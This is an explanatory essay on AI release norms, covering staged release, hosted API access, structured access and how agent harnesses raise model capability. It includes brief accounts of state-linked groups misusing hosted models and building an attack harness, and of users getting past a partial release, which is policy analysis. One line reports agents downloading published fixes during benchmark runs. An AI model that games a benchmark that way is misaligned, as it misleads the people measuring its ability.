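# Release norms for integrated AI systems: when commercial deployment calls for restricted use instead of full publication

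## From publishing research to selling access

Release norms are the written and unwritten customs by which AI developers decide how much of their work to share. A developer can release the research paper, code, data and trained model, or keep all of these and only let outsiders use the finished product. For a long time most researchers in machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from examples, shared their work freely or at least believed that they should. Since 2019 the companies with the most capable systems have moved towards keeping those systems on their own computers, selling access to them and setting terms for customers.

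### Models, systems and access

An AI model is a computer program that takes an input, such as a question, and produces an output, such as an answer. Nearly all current models learn from data. Training adjusts a very large set of numbers, called weights, until the outputs are good enough. Anyone with a copy of the weights and suitable hardware can run the model or alter it by training it further on new examples, which is called fine-tuning.

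A model on its own is not much of a product. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a survey of the science to which over 100 experts contributed, describes a separate stage of development called system integration, in which developers combine one or more models with other software until the result is ready for use. In the report's example, OpenAI's GPT-5 is a model that processes text, images and audio, while ChatGPT is a system that joins several models of different sizes to a chat window, web access, content processing and links to other applications. Integration can also add a filter that blocks harmful requests or answers. Increasingly, it adds what the report calls scaffolding, also commonly known as a harness, which is software that lets a model plan ahead, pursue goals and act on the world. The harness supplies the model with tools (such as a calculator),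 a memory, standing instructions and a loop in which the model can propose a step, see the result and propose the next. The models, harness, filters and interface together make up an integrated system.

Release and deployment are different, though people often use the words interchangeably. Releasing a model means making it available to people outside the developer, either as a download or through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. Deploying a system means putting it into use, which a company can do entirely internally. Under full publication, anyone can get everything needed to run, study, alter and rebuild a system. The developer of an open-weight model offers the weights for download but may withhold the training code and data. With hosted access, the system stays on the provider's servers, and customers send requests and receive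 answers through an app or an API.

A developer that sells access to a model also keeps more control after release than one that publishes the weights. Nobody can recall weights once they are public, as Bengio and colleagues point out. The host of a closed model can roll out a fix to every user at once and can close a user's account.

### Openness as the default

By the late 2010s, AI research had a strong norm of openness. *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research* (Whittlestone and Ovadya, 2019) cites the backlash against *Nature Machine Intelligence*, a new journal that put its papers behind a paywall, and the growing number of leading conferences that demanded code and datasets from authors. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (Howard, 2019) describes the AI community as usually extremely open about sharing trained models as well.

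The field benefited from openness. Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies, universities and civil society groups, credits openness with letting other groups rerun experiments and catch errors, and with letting newcomers learn by rebuilding existing work. Openness also helped useful technology reach the public when it might otherwise have served one owner. The same organisation argues that openness can be especially valuable for risky research because it lets more people work on reducing the harm. Openness often served the interests of researchers and companies too, since academic careers depend on publication and a company that gives away its software infrastructure can gain market power when others build on it.

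AI researchers never published as openly as the ideal called for. Whittlestone and Ovadya observe that few researchers or laboratories always published fully runnable systems, and that papers often lacked the models, data or code needed for straightforward replication, frequently for practical or commercial reasons. Selective release existed before 2019, but that year a developer gave a new reason for it, the danger of its own model.

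### GPT-2 and staged release

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training, including its weights). OpenAI had trained it only to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages, yet it could continue an opening passage with paragraphs of coherent prose. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) warned that people could use the model for misleading news articles, impersonation, automated abuse on social media, spam and phishing. OpenAI published a technical paper and a much smaller version of the model, but withheld the dataset, the training code and the full model's weights.

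OpenAI acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce the work, and hoped only to limit who would do so first and to give the field time for discussion. It called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. Its charter from the previous year had already predicted that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future".

The reaction among specialists was mostly hostile. Howard reported that academics in natural language processing, the study of how computers handle human language, largely thought the model nothing special and suspected a bid for media attention. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* disagreed. It rejected the comparison with Photoshop, an earlier tool for fakery that society had absorbed, arguing that fake media had never been so easy to produce and that people had never relied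 so heavily on social media for the truth. These positions conflict less than their tone suggests, because a model can be unremarkable and still be a sensible occasion to practise a decision that later models will make harder.

In May 2019 OpenAI settled on a method and a name for it. Staged release meant publishing a family of models gradually, smallest first, so that people could study each one before the next came out. The sizes went from 124 million parameters in February to 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November. Meanwhile OpenAI shared the larger versions with outside researchers under agreements, and their results fed into each decision:

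- Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text on a ten-point scale. The full model scored 6.91, the 774-million version 6.72 and the 355-million version 6.07. OpenAI took the small last step as a reason to go ahead.
- A centre on terrorism and extremism at the Middlebury Institute showed that fine-tuning could turn GPT-2 into a producer of propaganda for four ideologies, from white supremacy to jihadist Islamism.
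- OpenAI's own detector recognised about 95% of the full model's text. The company thought that too low for a detector to work unaided, having earlier estimated that a deployed one might need 99.9% or better.

When OpenAI published the full GPT-2 model, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". That finding is hard to interpret. The staged release may have prevented harm, GPT-2 may have had little potential for harm, or, as OpenAI conceded, misuse may have gone unseen. The delay also depended on others' restraint. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and none had yet published a model of the full size. Hugging Face, a company that develops language software, and the Allen Institute for AI with the University of Washington had openly adopted a similar approach for their own models. By November, larger models were public anyway, and OpenAI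 completed the staged release partly to give the field a full test case. According to MIT Technology Review, OpenAI concluded in its report on the process that both the staging and the research partnerships were worth repeating.

Staged release had a built-in weakness as a safety measure because no release could be undone. Evidence of misuse after the August release could have prevented the November one, but the 774-million-parameter model was already public and could not have been recalled.

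### The debate on publication norms

The dispute over GPT-2 raised a broader question about how the field should publish work that other people might misuse. Whittlestone and Ovadya found a conflict between openness and restriction in the Montréal Declaration, a 2018 statement of principles for responsible AI. One principle calls for restricting open access when misuse is highly probable and would endanger public health or safety. Another says that AI research should remain open and accessible to all.

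They proposed that disagreement comes mostly from differing beliefs about facts and only partly from differing values. People weigh the risks differently, including the risk that secrecy could concentrate control over AI in a few wealthy groups and nations. They also differ on whether restriction works. Sceptics expect another group to build and release the same thing soon, while supporters reply that even a short delay gives defenders time to prepare, as it does in computer security. The case for practising restriction on harmless systems also depends on when people expect far more dangerous ones. Practice makes sense if those systems are coming soon, but has mostly drawbacks if they are far off.

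Whittlestone and Ovadya also divided the decision into what to release, when to release it and to whom, with many combinations between publishing everything and publishing nothing. They were equally concerned with who decides. Biology has specialist organisations that classify microorganisms by risk, and computer security has established bodies through which researchers disclose dangerous flaws. AI had no equivalent, so each laboratory decided for itself. They argued that an established process would keep laboratories from using the risk of misuse as an excuse to withhold their advances.

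Partnership on AI spent two years convening researchers on these questions, which led to six recommendations in *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021). Authors should report more about their work, including its likely consequences and the computing power it took, and should routinely discuss consequences as part of their research. Research leaders should review consequences earlier and commend people who find problems. Conferences and journals should assess how seriously authors have considered consequences, and should send risky papers to a separate panel with wider expertise. That panel might redact a passage, release the work in stages, or restrict the code to vetted people.

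These measures apply to papers. The white paper acknowledges that in AI there is "often no clear line" between disseminating research and deploying a product, and it leaves protocols for deployment to later work. It also notes that outsiders can seldom tell whether a company is withholding data or code out of concern for the consequences or to protect its property, a difficulty that would grow. When the white paper appeared in May 2021, OpenAI had been selling access to its next model for almost eleven months.

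### GPT-3 becomes a service

GPT-3 was much more capable than GPT-2, and with it OpenAI gave up the sequence of ever larger downloads. On 11 June 2020 it announced an API through which approved customers could send text to the model and receive text back. It opened the service as a private beta, with companies such as Reddit and Quizlet among the early users. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for selling access instead of publishing the models:

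1. Revenue. Commercial income would help to pay for the company's research, safety and policy work.
2. The cost of running large models. The models were so large, and took so much expertise and money to run, that hardly anyone except bigger companies could have used a published copy. An API would bring them within reach of smaller firms.
3. The ability to respond to misuse. OpenAI could not predict every use, and it thought it "inherently safer" to begin narrowly and widen access over time than to publish a model whose access nobody could later adjust.

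Not all of these reasons count against publishing the weights. The cost of running the model is a good reason to offer an API, but a small firm that rents access loses nothing when a larger one downloads a copy. Revenue is a reason to withhold the weights, since a rival that had them could sell the same service, and so is the need to respond to misuse. The case for withholding GPT-3 therefore rested on revenue, which served the company, and on responding to misuse, which served the public. How much each mattered cannot be inferred from the decision alone.

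OpenAI controlled use by reviewing every application before it went live. It asked how open-ended and risky the application was, who its end users were and how the customer planned to deal with misuse. It considered applications that let anyone generate large amounts of text on any subject the most open to abuse, and suggested constraints such as human review, content filters and limits on length. It also promised to cut off customers whose products caused harm, for example through harassment, deception, radicalisation or spam. OpenAI could not have done any of this with GPT-2 once people had downloaded it. The researcher Toby Shevlane later argued for such arrangements in general, calling them "structured access".

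In a submission to a US government consultation, OpenAI (2024) gave a favourable account of its own record, describing how it had worked with Microsoft to detect and disrupt state-linked hackers who were using its GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 models. It argued that if those groups had had the weights, they could have run the models on their own hardware without dealing with the company. This is fair evidence that a company hosting a model can find and remove users it would never see if it had published the weights. It does not show how much damage the removals prevented or where the hackers went next. In the same submission, OpenAI noted that it had continued to publish the weights of some other models, including CLIP, which relates images to text, and Whisper, which transcribes speech.

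### GPT-4 and the withheld recipe

A company can withhold a model's weights and still explain how the model works, as OpenAI did when it published a research paper on GPT-3. In March 2023, OpenAI explained less about GPT-4. Its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives extensive test results, including a score around the top tenth of candidates on a simulated bar exam. The report discloses only three things about how GPT-4 was made: it is a Transformer, the standard design for language models; its training data were partly public and partly licensed; and human feedback shaped its later training. OpenAI withheld the rest of the architecture, including the model's size, as well as the hardware, computing power, dataset construction and training method.

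OpenAI's stated reasons were the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large models. Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, told Fortune (2023) that the secrecy was primarily about competition, because the company did not want rivals to replicate its achievement quickly, and that safety would become an important reason as models grew more capable. Partnership on AI had warned of confusion between these motives, which Sutskever's statement resolved in this case. OpenAI did promise further technical details to additional third parties who could advise it on weighing competition and safety against the scientific value of transparency. It also published Evals, its software for testing models such as GPT-4, but not the method for building GPT-4.

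### Six levels of release

By then "open" and "closed" poorly described what developers were doing. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, sorted the generative AI systems announced between 2018 and 2022 into six levels of access. The table pairs each level with one of Solaiman's examples and a more recent one.

| Level | What outsiders get | Solaiman's example | Recent example |
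|---|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing, or only an announcement | Gopher (DeepMind) | OpenAI's experimental model that reached gold-medal level on Mathematical Olympiad problems in 2025, unreleased at the time |
| Gradual or staged | Access that widens over time | GPT-2 (OpenAI) | Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic offered to selected organisations in 2026 |
| Hosted | Use through an app or website | DALL·E 2 at its launch (OpenAI) | Midjourney v7 (Midjourney) |
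| Cloud-based or API | Requests from the customer's own software, sometimes with fine-tuning | GPT-3 (OpenAI) | Claude models through Anthropic's API |
| Downloadable | The weights, with other components missing | OPT-175B (Meta) | DeepSeek R1 (DeepSeek) |
| Fully open | All components, including data and code | BLOOM (BigScience) | Apertus (a group of Swiss institutions) |

Solaiman uses "hosted" more narrowly than most people do, only for apps and websites, and gives APIs their own level because they allow more research. Unlike the other levels, the staged level describes a process rather than a state. GPT-2 began there and is now downloadable. A staged release can also move faster than planned. Stability AI first hosted its image generator Stable Diffusion and meant to release the weights later, but they leaked after 12 days. Separately from the level, a developer chooses between public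 access and gated access, which it grants only to people it has selected. Gating works better for hosted systems, where the provider can revoke access, than for downloadable ones, which a single authorised user can pass to anybody.

Researchers disagree even about which models belong at the top level. Solaiman counts BLOOM, a language model that over 1,000 researchers built in the open, as fully open. Bengio and colleagues place it one step lower because its licence forbids certain uses.

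Solaiman's timeline of the systems shows that open releases were the norm until GPT-2's staged release, after which restricted ones became more common. Language models with fewer than six billion parameters mostly stayed near the open end, while more powerful ones, especially from large companies, tended to be closed. The survey was not exhaustive, and the timing does not show that GPT-2 caused the shift. Models were also becoming more capable, expensive and valuable over the same years, and any of these changes could have led companies to withhold their weights.

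In late 2026, the developers of the most capable models generally keep the weights private and sell hosted access. Their usage policies set out what customers may do, and users they have vetted often get wider permissions. Some models are still released with open weights. OpenAI published two in August 2025, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues put the best open-weight models less than a year behind the best closed ones.

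## Components and the integrated system

A separate release norm for integrated systems makes sense only if they can do things their components cannot. If a system could do no more than its model, developers could decide how to release the model and publish everything else. Tests of separate components will miss any abilities that come from combining them, and a component that looks harmless may be the one part someone else still needs to build the system.

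### Gains that do not come from the model

Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use the term "non-model gains" for improvements in capability that need no advance in the underlying model. They work at Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, and they describe three such gains:

- Inference gain comes from spending more computation when a model is in use ("inference" is the field's word for running a trained model). The model may reason at greater length, or produce many answers and combine them. One technique of this kind brought a small Qwen model level with larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini.
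- Systems gain comes from what people add to a finished model, such as tools, elaborate instructions, a harness that coordinates several agents, or fine-tuning for a narrow purpose. The paper's main example is Big Sleep, Google's system for finding flaws in software.
- Asset gain comes from giving a model something that its developer and testers never had. A government might connect a model to its classified list of undisclosed software flaws, or to unpublished data on pathogens.

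The gains often occur together. For example, an agent that looks for security flaws needs tools to recognise them and a lot of computation to search large amounts of code. Asset gain is the hardest to measure because the assets are secret. The paper offers no measured case of it, but cites earlier research in which specialised data improved performance as much as a thousandfold increase in training computation would have.

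Goemans and colleagues are concerned with the minority of AI systems that add something important to what the underlying model can do. Most systems built on leading models, such as language-learning apps and customer service agents, do not.

### Big Sleep

Big Sleep began as a collaboration between Google DeepMind and Project Zero, Google's team of security researchers. Google Project Zero (2024) reported that the system found a previously unknown, exploitable flaw in SQLite, a widely used database engine. The system ran Gemini 1.5 Pro in a harness that let the model browse source code and use a debugger, a tool that runs a program and shows where it fails.

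The researchers gave the system recent changes to SQLite's code and asked it to look for related, unfixed problems. In the successful run, the model identified a possible flaw, wrote a test for it and ran the test, which failed because that copy of SQLite lacked an extension. The model read the error message, searched the code for a built-in substitute, rewrote the test and made the program crash. SQLite's developers fixed the flaw on the day they received the report, before it appeared in an official release.

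A model without tools might have suspected the flaw from reading the code, but it could not have run the test, learned from the error or confirmed the crash. The researchers noticed that the model was vague about the flaw before the crash and explained it clearly afterwards. Besides carrying out instructions, the harness therefore gave feedback that improved the model's analysis.

This was a demonstration, not a controlled experiment, and Google Project Zero did not report how the model performed without the tools. It did compare Big Sleep with fuzzing, an older technique that feeds a program many automatically generated inputs. Fuzzing failed to find the flaw in 150 hours of processor time, but the team still thought a fuzzer designed for the target would probably be at least as effective as Big Sleep. The Hacker News' *Google AI "Big Sleep" Stops Exploitation of Critical SQLite Vulnerability*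 (2025) later reported Google's announcement that the system had found another SQLite flaw before anyone could have exploited it.

### One model in different harnesses

Researchers can measure systems gain by keeping the model fixed and changing the harness. Starace (2026) did this in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* with five models and three harnesses, and registered the hypotheses before collecting the data. GAIA tests general assistants on tasks that require web browsing, reading files and multi-step reasoning. The simplest harness let the model alternate between thinking and acting. Another divided the work among a planner, an actor and a rater that reviewed progress. The third made the model write a complete plan before acting. Each model attempted 53 easier and 86 harder questions three times in each harness.

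On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56% with the simplest harness and 84% with the planner, actor and rater, a difference of 28 percentage points. These scores exclude attempts disrupted by a software fault on the provider's side. When Starace counted those attempts as failures, the gap between the best and worst harness was 14 points. GPT-5.5 was much less sensitive to the choice of harness, with a gap of 6 points.

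Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on their harness. Among the three Claude models, this held on the easier questions, where the gap fell from 25 points for the weakest model to 3 for the strongest. On the harder questions, the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points, and the strongest model had the largest. The gap probably shrank on the easier questions because a harness can add little when a model already answers most of them correctly. If so, harnesses will matter less for today's tasks as models improve, but they will still matter for harder ones.

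The experiment has two weaknesses. The simplest harness had somewhat different tools from the others, so the 28 points reflect both the tools and how the work was organised. This matters little for release decisions, since both are part of the harness. Starace also switched off the models' built-in reasoning to save money, so the planning harnesses may have done some of what the models would normally do themselves.

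Evidence from software engineering also suggests that a model's performance depends on its harness. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao et al., 2026) surveys published results on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems. OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 23.2% of them with a harness called SWE-agent, which lets the model explore and edit the code freely. It solved 38.8% with Agentless, which leads the model through a fixed sequence of locating the fault, repairing it and checking the repair. The survey also covers Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks. Among the 20 models it found with results from at least three harnesses, the median gap between a model's best and worst result was 13.6 points. These figures come from different teams with different settings and budgets, so they are less reliable than Starace's.

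Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Harness Engineering*, examined which parts of a harness produce the gain. They began with a bare harness whose only tool was a command line, and let an AI agent revise it over ten rounds. GPT-5.4's score on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0 rose from 69.7% to 77.0%. They then tested the parts by adding one revised part at a time to the bare harness:

| Part added to the bare harness | Tasks solved |
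|---|---|
| None | 69.7% |
| Long-term memory | 75.3% |
| Tools | 73.0% |
| Middleware (code that steps in between the model's actions, for example to force a final check) | 71.9% |
| System prompt (the standing instructions) | 67.4% |
| All four | 77.0% |

*Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, cites this experiment as support for its conclusion that tools, middleware and memory matter more than instructions. The experiment also shows that one cannot predict a system's performance by adding up the gains from its parts. The three separate gains total 11.1 points, but the complete harness gained only 7.3 because several parts prompted the model to repeat the same checks.

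The exact ranking of the parts is less certain. Each of the 89 tasks is worth more than a percentage point, and tools and middleware differ by about one task. The improvement also depended on the benchmark. On SWE-bench Verified it was only 0.4 points, from 75.2% with the bare harness to 75.6% with the finished one.

### Simple harnesses and better models

Elaborate harnesses often do little better than very simple ones. Mini-SWE-agent, a harness of roughly 100 lines of code, gives the model little more than a command line. Guo and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.5 solved 76.8% of SWE-bench Verified with it and 77.6% with OpenHands, a far larger harness.

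Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, identified a reason to distrust many reports of harness gains. A model often gets different results when it repeats the same tasks in the same harness, and earlier studies had not checked whether a new harness changed the score by more than a repeat would. Liu and Han ran seven models in mini-SWE-agent and two full products, Claude Code and OpenCode, and repeated runs of every model. On the 45 hardest tasks of SWE-bench Verified, changing the harness typically altered the outcome of 13% of tasks, the same share as running the same harness again.

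No harness was consistently best. On a larger set of tasks, the data ruled out differences of more than 5 points in eight of twelve comparisons. But OpenCode was 8 to 9 points behind the others with one Qwen model, and 14 points ahead of mini-SWE-agent with a DeepSeek model. The agents worked without internet access. In early trials with access, 71% of attempts by the DeepSeek and Qwen models had downloaded the published fix.

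Better models bring large gains as well. Guo and colleagues report that replacing Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude Opus 4 in one harness raised the score from 49.0% to 73.2%. Three other studies from late 2026 compared the effects of models and harnesses. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) ran eight models on 54 benchmarks, each model in two harnesses. *InfoOrgBench* (Ou, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested every combination of nine models and five harnesses on sorting records into folders. *DeltaScience* (2026) reports fewer model and harness swaps, on scientific problems.

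| Study | Effect of the harness | Effect of the model |
|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | Range of 0.087 on a scale from 0 to 1 | Range of 0.451 |
| Ou and colleagues | Less than 1 point on average | About 27 points between the best and worst model |
| Liu and Han, 45 hardest tasks | At most 1.5 points between harness averages | From 10 or 11 tasks solved to 36 or 37, all in Claude Code |
| *DeltaScience* | 11.0 points | 5.1 to 6.0 points |

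The comparison depends heavily on which models and harnesses the researchers chose. Shi and colleagues included both small, cheap models and some of the strongest then available, so one would expect the choice of model to have a large effect. One of the model swaps in *DeltaScience* was between two versions of the same model.

Averages can also hide a harness's effects. A harness that adds ten points to one model's score and takes ten from another's has an average effect of zero. *MedicalHarness* (2026) avoids this problem by dividing the variation in scores among the model, the harness, the interaction between them and the difference between repeated runs. The harness's share is then the variation from the harness and the interaction combined, divided by the total. *When Agents Fail* (2026) reports that changing the harness can reverse the ranking of models on a benchmark, so the interaction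 can be large enough to matter when comparing models.

Gu (2026) argues in *From Model Scaling to System Scaling* that a reported model score measures the model and its harness together. In response to sceptics who think most harnesses amount to the same simple loop, Gu points out that three of them handle memory differently: Claude Code, the personal assistant OpenClaw, and CheetahClaws, a research harness that Gu developed for the comparison. On coding tasks, however, Liu and Han found that such design differences seldom changed how many tasks a model solved, which mostly supports the sceptics.

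But nearly all of these studies compare one working harness with another. Going from no harness to any adequate one makes a larger difference. On WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on realistic websites, Guo and colleagues list GPT-4o's score as 13.1% by itself and 54.6% in the best harness. These results come from separate reports, but the gap is far larger than those between most harnesses. A system can therefore do things that its model cannot do alone, although short, widely known software often accounts for most of the difference.

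### Harmless harnesses and models without tools

A general-purpose coding harness contains no dangerous knowledge, so a developer can usually publish it without much worry. The same harness may be able to attack computers when combined with a model that is good at finding security flaws. Goemans and colleagues cite a Chinese state-sponsored group that in autumn 2025 built a complex harness with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The danger came from combining the harness and the model, but the company hosting the model was much better placed to stop the misuse than the author of a general-purpose harness would be.

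A system can also be less dangerous than its model. Filters and a narrow set of tools can prevent users from using some of the model's abilities, as long as they can't access the model another way. A provider can offer one model in two systems with different limits, as Anthropic did with Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5.

A strong model with no tools is harder to classify. The lack of tools is a weak safeguard, even though the model scores poorly on tasks that require action and so might seem to be only a component. Some dangerous uses require only an answer, such as an explanation of how to make a pathogen more harmful. For other uses, anyone who holds the weights can add a simple harness in about 100 lines of code. Even a user limited to a chat window can do the harness's work by hand, though slowly, by copying the model's commands into a computer and pasting back the results.

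### The reassembly problem

Outsiders may be able to rebuild a system from published components. Goemans and colleagues observe that once people know the recipe for a harness, it "proliferates freely", whereas a company can keep its model private. Harnesses for coding agents spread easily. Seven of the eleven agents that Barbaste and colleagues studied are open-source projects, and the researchers could examine Claude Code through a copy of its source code already in circulation. Within three months, OpenAI's Codex had adopted Claude Code's terms for one of its features word for word and could import Claude Code users' sessions and settings. Barbaste and colleagues also published a 90-line template for a basic harness.

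A harness can work with models it was not designed for. Lin and colleagues developed their harness with GPT-5.4, then used it unchanged with models from three other families. Those models' scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 rose by between 5.1 and 10.1 percentage points. DeepSeek V4 Flash gained the most, from 51.7% to 61.8%.

The three non-model gains differ in how easily they spread. A harness is software, so copying it costs almost nothing. A method for using more computation is just as easy to copy, but its users must pay for the computation every time. Asset gain stays with the asset's owner unless the asset leaks. Some of a system's performance may also remain in the weights. Liu and Han cite research in which models trained on examples from one harness lost as much as 29 points in another.

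A reassembled system can lack the original's safety controls. The full Codex harness has rules about permitted actions, a model that reviews requests for approval, and a sandbox that isolates the agent from the rest of the computer. Mini-SWE-agent, a simple harness, has limits on cost and the number of steps. It can solve nearly as many coding tasks as a full product, so someone who rebuilds a system may keep most of its usefulness but lose most of its safety controls.

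A developer that withholds its product but publishes components of it may still release much of the system. How much depends on what other people already have. If suitable weights are available for download, a specialised harness may be all that others lack. If good harnesses are public, as they are for coding, others lack only the weights, and keeping the harness secret protects little.

One objection is that the model still limits what the system can do. Big Sleep and other well-known demonstrations used models at or near the frontier, so controlling the best models would control the most dangerous systems. Goemans and colleagues agree that the model remains important, but argue that better harnesses and more computation let more people reach a dangerous level of capability with models that are easier to obtain. The measurements support both positions. Performance usually differs more between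 models than between harnesses, which makes the weights the most important component to protect. But Lin and colleagues show that a public recipe can also raise the performance of models that its creators do not control.

### A test for an integrated system

Since outsiders can supply missing parts, a list of what a release contains cannot settle whether it is a system. Goemans and colleagues suggest that developers ask what a person with given resources could achieve in a given time. Their question can be turned into a test with four steps:

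1. Choose a task that would cause concern and a realistic user. The task might be finding exploitable flaws in common software, and the user a competent programmer with a month and a few thousand dollars.
2. Add to the proposed release everything that this user could already obtain, including downloadable weights, paid access to hosted models, public harnesses and affordable computation.
3. Try the task with the complete set. Use several harnesses, including a very simple one, and repeat the runs so that chance does not decide the result.
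4. Try the task again without the proposed release, using only what was already available.

For release decisions, the components count as an integrated system if the user succeeds at the task in question with them and fails, or does much worse, without them. A commercial product that doesn't meet this test is still a system in the ordinary sense, but keeping it private would do little to stop people from doing the task.

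A general coding harness would normally fail the test, because public alternatives work about as well. The weights of a model much stronger than any available one would pass, even without tools. A specialised harness like Big Sleep's would pass if it let available models find flaws they would otherwise miss. A paper describing a training method would usually fail, because the programmer in the example could not afford to train a leading model.

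Failure in the third step is less informative than success, because the testers may just have chosen a poor harness. Testing Claude Opus 4.7 on GAIA's harder questions with only the simplest harness would have underestimated it by 28 points. The result can also become outdated, because a harness that adds little to today's downloadable models may add a great deal to next year's, and by then its developer will be unable to withdraw it. Developers should therefore test the harness with the strongest private model they can use as well as with public ones, to estimate what it will do once models that strong are freely available.

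## The argument for restricting a system once it is sold

A system can give people a dangerous ability that they would otherwise lack and still be worth publishing, because its benefits may be greater or because keeping it private may not prevent the harm. The case for restriction therefore has to show more than danger. Stated in full, it has five premises:

1. The system can cause serious harm.
2. Nobody can recall a published system, whereas a company that hosts one can change or withdraw access.
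3. The harm goes beyond what people could already do with available substitutes.
4. Commercial sale strengthens the case. It brings more users, most of them strangers to the seller, along with revenue to pay for monitoring and a company that courts can hold liable.
5. The losses to science, competition and independent checking are smaller than the harm avoided.

If all five hold, the developer should keep the system on its own servers and limit how people use it instead of publishing it in full.

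### Serious harm

Almost any general-purpose tool can do some harm, so premise 1 means little until someone specifies the harm and who would cause it. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, ask analysts to name the misuse, who is likely to attempt it and what resources they have. They also object to grouping different dangers together. For example, finding flaws in software and writing malware both count as "cybersecurity" but need separate analyses.

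The harm from some systems is already clear. For example, people have fine-tuned open image generators to make sexual images of specific individuals without their consent. With other systems, developers have had to guess at the harm, and have often guessed wrong. According to OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), the company had prepared mainly for misleading political content from GPT-3 and malware from Codex, its programming model. It then stopped hundreds of actors trying to misuse GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes, including spam for dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies. Such surprises make it harder to be confident that a system is dangerous or that it is safe, and more valuable to be able to change course after release.

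### Lending the tool and keeping the information

Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, gives the fullest defence of hosting as a safety measure. Earlier debates about publication treated a model as information that its developer could disclose or withhold. Shevlane points out that a file of weights is also a tool, which people with the right computer can use to write an essay or sort social media posts. A company that hosts the model can let people use it without letting them inspect or copy the weights, much as a key card opens certain rooms of a building.

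Shevlane doubts that developers can control use by disclosing only part of a system. Instructions for making something have many applications, and no partial version limits readers to the good ones. Microsoft researchers tried partial disclosure with DialoGPT, a chatbot that often produced offensive text. They published the model without the last piece of code needed to generate text. Some users then couldn't generate any, while others found substitute code online and could use the whole chatbot.

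Structured access combines two kinds of control:

- Use controls govern who may use the system and for what. A developer that wants to keep a model out of medical diagnosis could remove medical text from the training data, or it could leave the model alone and turn away customers who want to use it for diagnosis.
- Modification and reproduction controls stop users from altering the system or building their own version of it. Without them, a user could simply remove the use controls by retraining the model.

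Developers can try to build restrictions into software that runs on the user's own machine, for example by encrypting the weights or adding extra weights that ruin the model's performance if anyone changes them. Shevlane considers this difficult. A company that runs the model on its own servers can require users to log in, set different rules for different purposes, cap the number of requests, watch for violations and close accounts. Some laboratories that make DNA to order already work in a similar way, keeping the equipment and screening each order.

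Shevlane's *Sharing Powerful AI Models* connects this to the Collingridge dilemma, the theory that people understand a technology's effects only when it is too late to reverse them. A company that hosts its model can wait for evidence and then revise its rules. OpenAI, which hosted GPT-3, first capped the length of the model's output because it expected people to generate long misleading articles. A pilot study then showed that the caps had little effect on violations, and the company came to think that short messages might be the greater risk.

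A user who loses access to a system still keeps the answers already received, including details of any software flaws the system found. If a single answer is enough to cause harm, the host has to block it beforehand, because closing the account later does little to help. Withdrawing access can also hurt honest users. Kapoor and colleagues note that companies regularly retire hosted models, which leaves researchers unable to repeat their own experiments.

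A developer that hosts a model first can still publish its weights later. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) recommends that developers who intend to release weights host the model first and publish only if no substantial harm appears over a sufficient period. But a period without such harm is weaker evidence that publication is safe than it looks, because it shows how people behave with the provider's filters and monitoring in place, and publication removes both.

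### Harm beyond the available substitutes

The marginal risk of a release is the risk it adds to what would exist anyway. Kapoor and colleagues propose six steps for assessing it, which an analyst repeats for each kind of misuse:

1. Identify the threat, including the likely attackers and their resources.
2. Establish how much of this harm already happens without open models.
3. Establish which defences already exist, such as spam filters or criminal penalties.
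4. Look for evidence that open models add to the harm once those defences are taken into account.
5. Consider how easily society could build new defences, perhaps with the same models.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

They checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. Those six may have been right about the danger, but they had not shown that open models increased it.

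Kapoor and colleagues then made preliminary assessments of two risks. They judged the marginal risk from automated bug-finding low because attackers already had other automated tools, defenders could use the same models, and no attacker was known to have succeeded with an open one. They judged the marginal risk from sexual images made without consent considerable because fine-tuned open models let non-experts depict a specific person, users could easily get round the safeguards, and few defences looked workable. They made the bug-finding judgement in February 2024 and assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools. AI systems have since become far better at finding bugs, so applying the judgement to current systems would require repeating the analysis.

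The answer also depends on what full publication is compared with. A developer that will sell the system either way should compare the risk of publishing it with the risk of selling hosted access, rather than with the risk as things stand. If the host's safeguards are weak, hosted access is nearly as risky as publication, and withholding the weights achieves little. Kapoor and colleagues allow for this comparison and warn against assuming that a closed release is safe. With bug-finding, for instance, a host may be unable to tell an attacker from a security engineer, because both make the same requests.

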